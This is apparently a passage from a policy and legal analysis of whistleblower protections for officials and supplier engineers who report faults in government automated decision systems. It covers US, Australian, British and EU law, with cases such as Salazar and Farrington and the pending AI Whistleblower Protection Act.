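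| Sharing through Cloudflare, an outside internet company | DOGE employees used the service | DOGE employees shared data through it from 7 to 17 March; the agency cannot tell what they shared |
| Cloud copy of Numident | DOGE made a live copy without independent security controls | No mention |

The Cloudflare entry in Borges's column comes from a news report reproduced in *Trump administration admits DOGE accessed personal Social Security data* (Office of Representative Larson). Government lawyers wrote that the agency did not know about this use of Cloudflare until a recent review of records it obtained in or after October 2025. If the news report is right, Borges had mentioned this use in August, in a complaint that newspapers covered widely. In that case, the agency either failed to follow up its own chief data officer's warning or followed it up but left his role out of its explanation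 to the court.

The lawyers also disclosed that a DOGE member had emailed a DOGE adviser outside the agency an encrypted file that probably contained the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. Another DOGE member had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to find voter fraud and overturn election results. The agency referred two people to the Office of Special Counsel for possible breaches of the Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by federal employees.

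The filing makes Borges's account of DOGE's conduct in March more credible, but in it the government neither confirmed nor denied his central allegation, which is about a copy made after June. The broadcaster MS NOW therefore went too far in concluding that the Justice Department had implicitly acknowledged that Borges was right, after the administration had said in August that he was wrong. The filing also does not explain why colleagues stopped answering him.

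On 10 February, Frank Bisignano, the agency's commissioner, answered senators' questions about the filing. Bisignano (2026) wrote that the agency had found no evidence that anyone shared data with the political group, and that the special government employees in the information office had left in June 2025. He did not mention Borges. He described many new controls, including software that flags emails with large attachments or words such as "sensitive". Almost all of them monitor systems and employees. Only the annual training deals with warnings from staff, and it covers how to recognise and report a security incident. Email monitoring protects personal data, but it could also identify an employee who was sending evidence to a lawyer.

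### How often it happens

The best sources on how often staff suffer for reporting a problem are large surveys of public employees about whether they have reported wrongdoing and what happened next. Blake and Borges cannot show how often this happens.

In Australia, the Whistling While They Work project surveyed 7,663 public servants in 118 agencies. Brown (2008), in *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector*, reported that 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or co-workers had treated them badly as a result. The figure excludes people who had reported only personal grievances. Managers were responsible more often than co-workers. Intimidation, ostracism and heavier scrutiny of someone's work were more common than dismissal or demotion, which fits what Blake and Borges describe.

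American figures are higher. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, asked about wrongdoing in a 2010 survey that about 42,000 people answered. In *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), the board found that about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had faced reprisal or threats of it. The proportion was about the same in 1992.

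The two rates have different denominators, so they do not show that American agencies treat staff worse. The Australian figure covers everyone who reported wrongdoing, while the American one covers only those who believed others knew they had reported it. Suppose half of the Americans who report wrongdoing are identified, a third of those suffer reprisal or threats, and none of the others do. The rate among all who report would be about 17%, below the Australian figure. The definitions of harm also differ. The Australian rate counts unpleasant treatment by co-workers, and the American one counts threats that nobody carried out.

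The American result also suggests that caseworkers are most at risk in an agency that uses automated decisions. A caseworker who reports a strange output usually has to identify the file, and the file shows who handled it. Her manager will know who sent the report even if the form does not ask for her name. A data scientist who finds a pattern in a table that 20 colleagues can open is harder to identify.

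Both surveys are old. They cover wrongdoing in general, from theft to waste, and neither singled out staff who worked with automated systems. Reprisal might be more likely against someone who reports a fault in a large automated scheme than against someone who reports a colleague for stealing, because the report may threaten a budget, a contract and a minister's promise. But a caseworker who reports a software bug accuses nobody of dishonesty, and managers may treat most such reports as routine. The surveys do not show which effect is larger.

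Respondents also judged for themselves whether they had been treated badly and why. Some will have blamed their report for a missed promotion that had another cause. Others will never have learned that a manager kept them off a project because of their report. The first error raises the measured rate and the second lowers it, by unknown amounts.

### Why famous cases give a higher rate

Studies of well-known whistleblowers find much more reprisal than staff surveys do, and most of the gap could come from how people enter the sample. People who lose their jobs after reporting an error have more reason to call a journalist or a lawyer than people who are thanked and go back to work.

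Suppose 1,000 public servants report problems and their agencies treat 200 of them badly. Of those 200, 20 go to court or to the press, compared with 4 of the other 800. Before anyone runs a staff survey, 50 of the 200 and 40 of the 800 have left.

| Group | Treated badly | Not treated badly | Share treated badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who reported | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| People who went to court or the press | 20 | 4 | 83% |
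| People still employed when the survey takes place | 150 | 760 | 16% |

A survey of current staff would give a more accurate rate of reprisal than the public cases, which suggest that reprisal is nearly certain. The survey would still underestimate the rate, because the people who fared worst are more likely to have left. Blake and Borges, for example, have both left their agencies, so a later survey of staff there would miss them.

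The high rate of sidelining among public cases can itself discourage staff from reporting problems. An analyst who has read only about ruined careers may keep quiet about a fault that her manager would have been glad to correct. Agencies could counter this by publishing what happened after ordinary reports, including how many led to a correction and whether the people who made them were still in the same jobs a year later.

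Court records are an even poorer guide to how often staff are mistreated. In *The hard truth about whistleblowing in Australia*, an opinion piece for Independent Australia, Carney cites evidence to a 2025 Senate inquiry that about 80 whistleblower cases had reached judgment under Australian federal law. Carney says a court ordered compensation in only one of them, for A$5,000. If 22% of people who report problems are treated badly, 80 judgments can represent only a tiny fraction of those mistreated. The count also leaves out settlements, which employers have good reason to offer when a claim is strong. The single award therefore shows that people rarely win money in court, but it can't be used to estimate how often agencies mistreat them.

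### Why quiet reassignment is hard to prove

Sidelining usually consists of small decisions that managers are entitled to make, such as who attends a meeting or whose work to check this month. Often nobody writes down the reasons for these decisions, whereas a dismissal comes with a letter that gives a date and a reason.

Sometimes the employee can at least prove that their treatment changed. Suppose an agency normally checks one in ten of its officers' decisions, chosen at random. In the month after an officer testifies, it checks 15 of her 50 decisions. The chance of selecting at least 15 at the normal rate is less than one in 10,000, so luck is not a credible explanation. The agency's logs would contain these numbers, and an officer in Blake's position could ask a court to order the agency to produce them.

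But the numbers would not show why the checks increased. The manager could answer that the officer had been distracted and that her error rate was rising. Her lawyer would then need to compare her with colleagues who had similar error rates and had not testified. A small team may have no such colleague. The extra checks will also turn up more errors, which the manager can then cite to justify the checks.

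Reorganisations make the comparison even harder. Bisignano told the Senate that the Social Security Administration had been working under a new structure since June 2025 but did not announce it officially until 3 September. Borges resigned five days before the announcement. An official who stops receiving information during such a change cannot easily tell whether leaders are avoiding him or have given part of his job to someone else. A reorganisation left a similar doubt about how Sandra Palmen was treated in the Dutch benefits branch.

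Employers also control most of the evidence of motive. In 2026 an Australian appeal court considered this problem under the whistleblower law for companies, which is separate from the law for public servants. According to Mondaq's *Briefing Note*, the court held that an employer is liable only if its awareness of the disclosure was one of its actual reasons for acting. The note advises companies to record their reasons for any decision that could harm a whistleblower at the time they make it. Such records protect an employer that had a genuine reason, but a dishonest manager can also use them to record a more acceptable reason than the real one.

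Employees can improve their position by keeping their own dated record of what they reported, to whom, and what their duties were before and after the report. In an agency that handles personal data, they can't copy files they have no right to keep. A caseworker can still write down the date of a report, its reference number and the type of error without taking claimants' details home.

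## How whistleblower law for public employees decides a claim

An employee who loses her duties after reporting a fault can rarely prove what her manager was thinking. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which Congress strengthened in 2012, eases this problem for US federal staff. Once an employee has proved a few facts about her report and its timing, the agency has to prove that it would have treated her the same way without the report. She must show that she held a post the Act covers, made a protected disclosure and faced a personnel action because of it, according to *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), a legal guide for Congress by the Congressional Research Service.

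The Act covers most staff of federal executive agencies, along with former employees and job applicants. It does not cover people who work for states, counties or private contractors, so the hotline workers in Allegheny County and the benefit staff in Michigan would need protection from another law. The Constitution gives them little protection. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech does not stop a public employer from restricting what staff say as part of their official duties. A caseworker's email to her manager about a wrong output probably counts as such speech.

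### When a wrong output counts as wrongdoing

The Act protects an employee who reasonably believes that her information shows one of five things: a breach of a law, rule or regulation, a substantial and specific danger to the public's health or safety, an abuse of authority, gross mismanagement, or a gross waste of money. Her belief is reasonable, even if she is wrong, if a disinterested observer could reasonably reach the same conclusion from the essential facts that she knew or could readily have found out.

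A data scientist may find that test harder to meet than a caseworker would, because a judge could expect someone who can see the whole caseload to run the obvious check before alleging that a system breaks the law.

The Act also protects a report of a potential violation, provided it is "real and immediate". A programmer who sees before launch that the software misreads a statute can therefore report it without waiting for harm to occur. But the Act does not protect reports of trivial violations or of minor slips by people doing their jobs conscientiously. It also does not protect what the courts call "general philosophical or policy disagreements" with an agency's decisions.

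The law therefore may or may not protect a report that disputes a system's accuracy, depending on what the employee says is wrong. The table applies the tests to invented reports.

| What the employee reports | Closest legal category | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The software counts the same wages twice, so people repay money they do not owe | Violation of law | Protected |
| The score was wrong in one file, and a colleague has corrected it | Minor slip | Not protected |
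| A different model would make fewer errors | Policy disagreement | Not protected |
| Tests show three times as many errors as managers claim, and they go on stopping benefits on the system's word | Gross mismanagement or abuse of authority | Arguable |
| Managers removed those test results from a report, which hid the fact that the system was breaking the law | Suppression of analysis | Probably protected |

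The first report is the easiest to defend because the employee can compare a fixed rule with the statute. A learned risk score is only meant to be right more often than chance, so a wrong score for one person does not by itself break a rule. To allege a violation of law, the employee would have to identify a separate legal duty, such as the ban on discrimination that the Dutch benefits branch breached when it used applicants' nationality in its model. As agencies replace rules with models, employees may get weaker protection for equally careful warnings.

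An analyst who can't identify a broken law must rely on the vaguer categories. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which decides these cases, treats gross mismanagement as conduct that creates a substantial risk of serious harm to an agency's ability to carry out its mission. Abuse of authority includes an arbitrary use of power that harms any person's rights. A manager who keeps stopping benefits after seeing proof that the score is mostly wrong might meet either definition, but one who accepts a 6% error rate because the old manual process had 8% probably would not.

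Since 2012 the Act has also covered reports of censorship, which it defines as any effort to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information". The Congressional Research Service says these reports get the same protection as other disclosures. This provision is probably the most useful part of the Act for data scientists, because it shifts the dispute from whether the model is good enough to whether someone hid the results.

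The form of a report matters much less than its content. An employee can make a disclosure informally, in conversation, to her supervisor or even to the person responsible for the problem. Courts once ruled that telling a wrongdoer about his own misconduct did not count as a disclosure, and neither did repeating information already known, but Congress overturned both rulings in 2012. Those rulings would have excluded many caseworkers, who usually report to the manager running the system and often describe a fault that a colleague has already mentioned. The Act also protects disclosures to the press, unless a statute specifically forbids releasing the information or an executive order keeps it secret for defence or foreign policy reasons.

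### Personnel actions and the burden of proof

The Act's list of personnel actions includes promotions, pay, transfers, appraisals and discipline, and ends with any other significant change in duties, responsibilities or working conditions. Threats to take these actions count too. The Act therefore covers many ways of sidelining an employee, since transfers are listed and losing the main part of a job is plainly a significant change. Being left out of one meeting probably isn't, but a long exclusion that stops someone from doing her job might be.

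Anthony Salazar's case shows how such actions can build up. He supervised drivers at a Veterans Affairs health system in Los Angeles. In October 2013 he told his managers by email that another programme had left vehicle keys and payment cards unsecured, that vehicles were missing and that someone might have used the cards fraudulently. Internal investigators criticised his supervisor, who received a letter of counselling. The supervisor held Salazar partly responsible for the letter. He then delayed Salazar's training, changed his performance standards, told him his work was unacceptable and put him on an improvement plan. The agency dismissed Salazar in February 2015.

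In *Salazar v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2022), the Merit Systems Protection Board upheld the finding that Salazar's disclosures were a contributing factor in the agency's actions against him. A contributing factor need not be the main reason. Under what lawyers call the knowledge/timing test, an employee can prove one without direct evidence of motive by showing that the official knew about her report and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to connect the two.

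The agency then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. This is a much higher standard than the balance of probabilities that applies to the employee. Judges weigh the three Carr factors, named after a 1999 court case against the Social Security Administration:

- how strong the agency's evidence for its action was
- how much motive the officials had to retaliate
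- how the agency treated similar employees who had not disclosed anything

The last factor depends on a comparison that often can't be made in small teams. Under this Act, its absence is mainly a problem for the agency, because the agency has to prove its explanation.

### The Special Counsel and the Board

Someone who believes she has suffered reprisal normally complains first to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates. If it finds reprisal, it recommends a remedy to the agency and can ask the Board to order one. If it closes the case, or 120 days pass, she can take her own claim to the Board. A dismissed employee can also raise reprisal in an ordinary appeal against the dismissal. Either route can end in a federal appeals court.

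The Special Counsel also accepts reports of wrongdoing even if no one has faced retaliation for making them. It has 45 days to decide whether a report is substantially likely to be correct. If it decides that one is, the agency head must investigate and send back a signed report, normally within 60 days. The Special Counsel then sends that agency report to the President and the relevant committees of Congress. It cannot name the employee without her consent unless a danger or crime is imminent.

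This procedure can force an agency to answer the substance of a warning, which Colleen Taylor could not do by writing to Robodebt's managers. But the agency still investigates itself. The screening test also favours analysts who have good evidence, since a caseworker with two odd files will struggle to show a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing.

Reprisal claims can take years. Almost eight years after Salazar lost his job, the Board sent his case back to a judge to decide whether the agency could prove its defence. Part of that delay occurred because the Board had too few members to decide appeals between 2017 and 2022.

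### Staff whose job is to find faults

An extra rule applies to reports made as part of the job, which American lawyers call duty speech. In 1998 a federal appeals court ruled that a government inspector had no protection for reporting that private parties were breaking conservation plans, because reporting them was his job. Congress changed the law in 2012 to protect such reports, but it attached a condition, which it narrowed in 2017. The condition, in section 2302(f)(2) of title 5 of the US Code, now applies to employees whose principal job is "to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing". If they make a disclosure in the normal course of their duties, they must prove that the agency acted in reprisal, with an improper, retaliatory motive.

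The Senate committee behind the 2012 law was thinking of auditors. Managers judge auditors by the wrongdoing they report, so almost any appraisal of an auditor is in some sense a result of her disclosures. Under the ordinary test, an agency that marked her down for careless reports would have trouble proving it would have done the same if she had never written them. The committee still wanted to protect an auditor whose agency punished her for "refusing to water down a report". Its reasoning is sound for appraisals, but much weaker for a transfer or dismissal that the agency says had nothing to do with the quality of her reports.

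Salazar's first judge applied the extra condition and ruled against him. The Board reversed the ruling because, although he had made his reports as part of his normal duties, his main work was supervising staff and dealing with customers. His job description mentioned "audits as directed", but nothing showed that managers routinely asked him for audits or that his post existed for that purpose. On this reasoning, the ordinary test should apply to a caseworker who reports a faulty output, and also to a data scientist who builds models.

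Nikesha Williams had a job closer to quality control, inspecting the defence contractor Raytheon's work for the Defense Department. The department dismissed her in 2016, during her probationary period, and she said this was reprisal for reporting faults she had found. A judge threw out her claim without a hearing because she had not plausibly alleged a retaliatory motive. In *Williams v. Department of Defense* (2023), the Merit Systems Protection Board ruled that an employee does not have to meet this extra condition to get a hearing. It left the judge to decide whether investigating wrongdoing was her principal job.

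If it was, the judge had to weigh all the evidence of motive, including what the officials knew, how soon they acted, how good their reasons were and whether her reports were aimed at them personally. He also had to consider whether they had a motive to retaliate and how they treated similar staff. Several of these overlap with the Carr factors, on which the agency has to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. Under section 2302(f)(2), however, the employee has to prove her case.

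### A safety inspector who lost

Kim Farrington inspected flight attendant training for the Federal Aviation Administration. In March 2003 an AirTran plane made an emergency landing in New York, and attendants struggled to open a tail exit. Guyer's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* gives Farrington's side of what followed. She sent a senior manager an 11-page report on the airline's training, and told federal accident investigators that attendants had practised on a mock-up of the wrong aircraft. In June AirTran asked the agency to remove her from overseeing its training. By September her managers had stopped her from communicating directly with the airline, and in August 2004 the agency proposed to dismiss her.

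The Merit Systems Protection Board rejected Farrington's claim in *Farrington v. Department of Transportation* (2023). It held that she had made all her disclosures in the normal course of her duties, even though the senior manager was four or five levels above her and the accident investigators worked for a different agency. Her job description mentioned taking part in accident investigations and reporting findings to regional managers. The Board also agreed with the judge that she had not proved reprisal, so it did not consider whether the agency could prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence.

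Renner (2025), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Senators Charles Grassley and Ron Wyden*, argued that the Board had skipped a step by not finding that investigating and disclosing wrongdoing was Farrington's principal job. The criticism is strong because the judge had described her as responsible for investigating and reporting wrongdoing, which does not make it the main part of her job. The Board's own additions to the ruling dealt with whether she had used normal channels. Renner also pointed out that the Supreme Court had warned in *Garcetti* against relying on job descriptions, which often differ from the work people actually do. An employer could add a line about reporting irregularities to almost any job description.

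The ruling is mainly useful as a warning. The Board marked it nonprecedential, so judges do not have to follow it, though they do have to follow Salazar's case. The extra condition applies only to disclosures made in the normal course of duties. This gives analysts whose main job is finding wrongdoing an awkward incentive to report it outside the normal channels, where they may be better protected. Farrington's experience suggests that they may have to go far outside those channels to get that protection.

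### Two reports of the same fault

Suppose a federal benefits agency uses fixed-rule software to calculate overpayments. The software counts wages twice when two records spell an employer's name differently, a fault that Robodebt also had. A caseworker notices the error in three files and emails her manager. A quality analyst, whose main job is to look for violations in finished cases and report them, finds it in 12 of 200 cases and includes it in his monthly report to the same manager. Six weeks later, the manager moves both of them to a unit that scans paper records, saying the unit is short of staff.

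After hearing the evidence, the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the manager would have moved them anyway and a 40% chance that he was punishing them. The law does not put a percentage on clear and convincing evidence, but 60% is well short of it.

| Question | Caseworker | Quality analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Could an observer reasonably think the software was breaking the law? | Yes | Yes |
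| Is the transfer a personnel action? | Yes | Yes |
| What do the manager's knowledge and the six-week gap prove? | That the report was a contributing factor | The same, but not a retaliatory motive by themselves |
| Must the employee prove a retaliatory motive? | No | Yes, and 40% is too low |
| Must the agency prove that it would have acted anyway? | Yes, and 60% is too low | No, because the claim has already failed |
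| Result | Wins | Loses |

The analyst had the better evidence of the fault and the same evidence about the manager, but he loses because of his job. His best argument would be that his principal task is measuring errors, most of which are honest mistakes rather than wrongdoing. He also has to maintain that this error was evidence of a violation of law. The two claims are in some tension but compatible, since someone who looks for mistakes all day will occasionally find an illegal one. Williams's case left open how the Board would treat such a job.

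### The petition and the bill

Farrington appealed to the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews most of the Board's decisions. In February 2025 the court affirmed the Board's ruling in one line, without giving reasons. She then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether courts may affirm a ruling without giving reasons and what the "normal" course of duties means. The Court refused to hear the case on 24 November 2025, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Farrington v. Department of Transportation*. This leaves the meaning of the extra condition to the Board and the lower courts, though the refusal is not an endorsement of the ruling.

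Congress had tried to improve this kind of scrutiny by letting employees take whistleblower appeals to other federal appeals courts as well, so that judges could learn from one another's disagreements. Renner argued that a ruling without reasons defeats that purpose, because other courts have no reasoning to examine.

On 16 March 2026, Senators Grassley, a Republican, and Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a bill to remove the extra condition. *S. 4100* (2026) would delete section 2302(f)(2) and add these employees' reports to the list of disclosures that keep their protection. The quality analyst in the example would then face the same test as the caseworker and would win on the same evidence.

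Government Executive's *New bills would extend whistleblower protections to more feds* (2026) reports that Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, who supports the bill, said a recent Board decision had "canceled normal whistleblower rights" for everyone whose job description lets them act on problems they find. Devine's organisation helped to represent Farrington. If he meant Farrington's case, he overstated its effect, because Salazar's case still binds judges and protects most such people. But an employee can't know in advance how a judge will describe her principal job, and this uncertainty could deter her from reporting a fault.

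The bill has been referred to a Senate committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 4100 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, an undated tracking page, lists no later stage. If Congress does not pass the bill before a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, a date given in the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026), the senators will have to reintroduce it.

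### Changes to job protection and the bodies that hear claims

In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets employment rules for the federal government, created a category called Schedule Policy/Career for career officials whose posts influence policy. According to OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service*, these officials are at-will employees, so an agency can dismiss them without the usual procedures and they have no right of appeal. The ban on reprisal still applies to them in principle, but OPM announced that their own agencies would enforce it instead of the Special Counsel.

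A presidential order in June 2026 gave agencies one week to reclassify about 8,000 posts (Wagner, 2026, *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). The first posts were in human resources, law and finance, according to an opinion piece in The Contrarian, *The Trump Administration’s March to the Spoils System*. Caseworkers and most data scientists don't obviously influence policy, so they are less exposed than the lawyers and policy officials who judge whether a system is legal. In Robodebt's early days, lawyers and policy officials gave the clearest warnings.

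OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told reporters that disagreement would matter only if it led staff to "actively thwart or undermine" the administration's priorities (Federal News Network, *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees*, 2026). The distinction is reasonable, but a lawyer who refuses to approve an unlawful scheme may appear to be thwarting those priorities, and under the new rules her agency would decide whether she was.

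OPM has published a template policy on reprisal but does not prescribe how agencies must enforce it. POGO, a group that campaigns for government oversight, argues in *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* that protection without independent enforcement will be "merely symbolic". That is a fair description when an agency's leaders are responsible for the reprisal, because an employee's claim then depends on the people she is accusing. It may be too pessimistic for agencies with conscientious leaders.

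The Board has also become less independent. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents have unlimited authority to dismiss members of independent agencies. The next day it declined to hear former Board member Cathy Harris's challenge to her own dismissal, according to Jarvis (2026), in *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. Harris had taken part in deciding all three cases described above.

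Moynihan's *Politicization in the shadow of the shadow docket* cites a New York Times report that a White House aide pressed Henry Kerner, the Board's acting head, while he was under consideration for the permanent job. Officials reportedly told Kerner they expected him to follow the Justice Department's opinions on presidential power. The report was about the power to dismiss staff and does not show that the Board decided any whistleblower's case differently. But an analyst whose warning embarrasses the White House now has to bring her claim to officials whom the President can remove.

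A separate dispute could weaken the Act further. The administration has dismissed some employees by citing Article II of the Constitution directly, which sets out the President's powers. In June 2026 the full Federal Circuit agreed to hear a challenge to such dismissals (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). If the courts accept that these powers override statutory job protections, agencies might try the same argument against whistleblower claims.

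Charles Baldis, Trump's nominee to lead the Office of Special Counsel, received no individual questions at his Senate hearing in June 2026. The committee's senior Democrat said that the FBI had not finished his background check, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration faces bipartisan pushback as lawmakers vet a slew of nominees* (2026). In August, the Senate confirmed a group of oversight and workforce nominees, several of whom were to lead agencies that the administration had downsized or weakened, Newhouse (2026) reports in *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate*.

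The text of the Act has not changed, and most caseworkers can still use its tests. But it is now less certain that the people applying those tests can safely rule against the government.

### Australia's disclosure law and the Boyle ruling

Australia's Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013 protects federal officials who report "disclosable conduct", which includes illegal conduct and maladministration. Maladministration includes conduct that is unreasonable, unjust, oppressive or negligent. The official needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information tends to show disclosable conduct. These categories suit reports about software better than the American ones do, because an agency can run a system unreasonably or negligently without breaking a statute.

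The Act does not cover mere disagreement with government policy, which matters when Cabinet has approved a system. Robodebt's managers could have described an objection to income averaging as a policy disagreement. An officer who reported that the software counted wages twice would have had a stronger claim, because no policy required double counting. The same distinction applies to the aged-care algorithm. An official who thinks its funding levels are too low disagrees with the legislation, but one who finds a mistake in the unlegislated equations may have found maladministration.

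Officials normally have to report inside government first, to a supervisor or an authorised officer. They can go to the press only in limited circumstances, for example if the internal investigation was inadequate. A supervisor who receives a report that could concern disclosable conduct must pass it on, so the Act can apply even if the official does not cite it. A vague complaint may still fail. In Jeannie-Marie Blake's pending case, the Commonwealth denies receiving her concerns about lawfulness.

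Richard Boyle's prosecution exposed a gap in this protection. Boyle, a debt-collection officer at the Australian Taxation Office, reported in 2017 that colleagues were using aggressive methods to recover money from taxpayers. His complaint did not concern an automated system. After the office dismissed it, he went to journalists. Prosecutors charged him over things he had done while gathering evidence, including recording conversations and photographing taxpayers' information.

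Boyle argued that the Act's immunity covered this preparation. A South Australian judge ruled in 2023 that the immunity covered only the disclosure itself, and the state's Court of Appeal agreed in 2024. Boyle pleaded guilty to four charges in 2025, and the court did not record a conviction.

The ruling creates a particular difficulty for analysts, because a report about a pattern of wrong outputs is persuasive only with examples, and the examples contain personal data. An analyst who copies them as evidence may commit an offence even if her report is lawful. If she gives the investigator only reference numbers, her report depends on his willingness to retrieve the files.

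The Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian legal advocacy group, reviewed every whistleblowing judgment up to April 2023 and found almost no successful claims. Independent members of parliament have proposed a Whistleblower Protection Authority to support whistleblowers and investigate reprisals against them. It would do some of the work of the American Special Counsel, so officials would not have to pay for their own investigations. Recent events in the United States suggest that its value would depend on how hard it was for the government to dismiss its head.

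### Claims in British employment tribunals

British law has no equivalent of the Special Counsel for most public employees. A worker who has suffered for making a disclosure brings her own claim to an employment tribunal, after notifying Acas, the state conciliation service. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a disclosure that she reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show certain failings, including a crime, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to health or safety, or a breach of a legal obligation.

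A whistleblower has to give facts. An asylum caseworker who writes only that the summary tool is unreliable may not have disclosed any information in the legal sense. If she writes that a summary left out a claimant's account of torture, and that a colleague refused the claim without reading the transcript, she has described a possible breach of the duty to consider the evidence. Data protection law may also help her, because it requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. A complaint about a model's accuracy can therefore sometimes count as a complaint about a broken legal obligation, though this is harder to argue in the United States.

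The test depends on what the employer did. If it transferred a worker or left her out of meetings, she wins if her disclosure materially influenced the decision, and the employer has to show its reason for acting. If it dismissed her, she wins only if the disclosure was the main reason. The Act has no separate test for staff whose job is to find faults, so auditors and caseworkers are treated alike. The tribunal rules on how the employer treated the worker and has no power to order the department to correct the software.

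The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, as the government introduced it in September 2025, placed a duty of candour on public authorities and officials dealing with inquiries and created an offence of misleading the public. The duty could make it riskier for managers to withhold an analyst's warning from an inquiry, but it would not by itself help an analyst whose managers transferred her before any inquiry began.

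## Protection for suppliers' staff and for people who report AI risks

Whistleblower laws for public employees mostly do not cover engineers at the companies that build automated decision systems. Those engineers may have the only technical evidence of a fault, because agencies that buy risk scores often do not get the code, the training data or the supplier's test results.

At the benefit agency described earlier, the risk score picked 25% of claimants with two surnames for fraud checks, and about 4% of everyone else. An analyst there can measure the gap but can't explain it from her table. An engineer at the supplier can fill in the surname that the bank left out and run the model again on the same claimants. If the gap disappears, the name matching, not fraud, caused it.

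But the engineer may have signed a confidentiality agreement. The best-known examples come from leading AI developers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. An engineer who writes welfare software seldom has millions in shares to lose, but an ordinary confidentiality clause may still deter her if she would have to pay a lawyer to find out what she can legally disclose.

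Suppose the agency is a city welfare office. The analyst emails her manager that the score is biased, the engineer tells her own manager the cause, and both lose their main duties. The table shows how four laws and bills would treat them.

| Law or bill | Status in November 2026 | City analyst | Supplier's engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Pending in the Senate | Doubtful | Protected if she reasonably believes the bias breaks federal law |
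| Contractors' whistleblower bill (US) | Passed the Senate in April 2026 | Probably protected if a federal grant pays for the programme | Protected if her company's work comes under a federal contract or grant |
| EU whistleblower directive and Article 87 of the AI Act | In force | Protected if she reports a suspected breach of data protection law or the AI Act | Same |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Not protected | Not protected |

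### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would protect people who report either of two things. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire emerging AI technology, meaning a system at or above the state of the art. An unguarded copy of a leading developer's newest model would qualify, but a welfare office's risk score would not. The copy of Social Security data that Charles Borges reported would not qualify either, because it was personal data and not AI technology.

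The second is an "AI violation", which is either a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The first form best fits the case of the two surnames, though not perfectly. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, and two surnames are customary in Spanish-speaking countries. But the Supreme Court has read that ban as covering only intentional discrimination. The engineer's finding that a name-matching fault caused the gap helps to prove the bias but makes intent harder to prove. If managers keep using the score after she has told them, an allegation of intent becomes more plausible. She would have a simpler claim if the extra checks delayed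 food assistance beyond a federal deadline. She would need only a reasonable belief that there was a violation, as federal staff do under the Whistleblower Protection Act, but a breach of state or city law alone would not count.

Sayidali and colleagues consider the danger provision the bill's defining feature, because many of the most serious risks from advanced AI are not yet illegal. They describe the bill as protecting employees who disclose a danger, but the provision's wording covers only a failure to respond to a danger. An engineer who is the first to report a danger might therefore be unprotected, because nobody has yet had a chance to respond. A court might treat the danger's continued existence as a failure to respond, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words. For welfare systems, the provision would mostly help people who report threats to health, such as a model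 that wrongly cuts home care. A wrong debt of A$3,000 can ruin a household but would not usually be considered a danger to public health.

The bill's definition of AI covers any risk score learned from data, including one built into an "agency business process". It probably excludes Robodebt's averaging rule, which involved no learning and imitated no human skill. Australia's aged-care algorithm, which combines fixed rules with a layer of equations fitted to data, would be borderline. An employee who reports a wrong output can't always tell which kind of system produced it, so her protection could depend on a technical fact she doesn't know.

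### Government employees under the bill

The bill defines an employer as any "person", including a company or other entity, who pays someone for work and is engaged in commerce or an activity affecting it. This definition would cover a bank or private hospital that uses a model, although The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the protected staff as those of AI companies. The bill also covers independent contractors and former staff.

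American courts normally assume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government and the states unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the bill does not mention government employers. It therefore almost certainly does not protect a federal or state employee who uses a faulty benefits model. The bill's reference to an agency's business process doesn't change this, because it describes the software, not the employer. That reference does help the supplier's engineer, whose model counts as AI even when a government office uses it.

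Cities are harder to classify. In *Cook County v. United States ex rel. Chandler* (2003), the Supreme Court held that local governments are "persons" who can be sued under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. It had ruled the other way on states three years earlier. The city analyst could rely on the 2003 ruling, but the city would argue that paying welfare is not commerce and that Congress had private companies in mind. Her argument is respectable, but it offers little reassurance when she is deciding whether to email her concerns.

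### Whom the engineer could tell

Under the bill, the engineer could report to her supervisor, to someone at her company with authority to deal with the problem, to a regulator or law enforcement agency, or to Congress. The list does not include the company's customers. A city welfare office that buys a risk score is not the supplier's regulator, so the bill would probably not protect an engineer who warns the office directly, even though the office could stop using the score the same day. The bill also would not protect her for going to the press.

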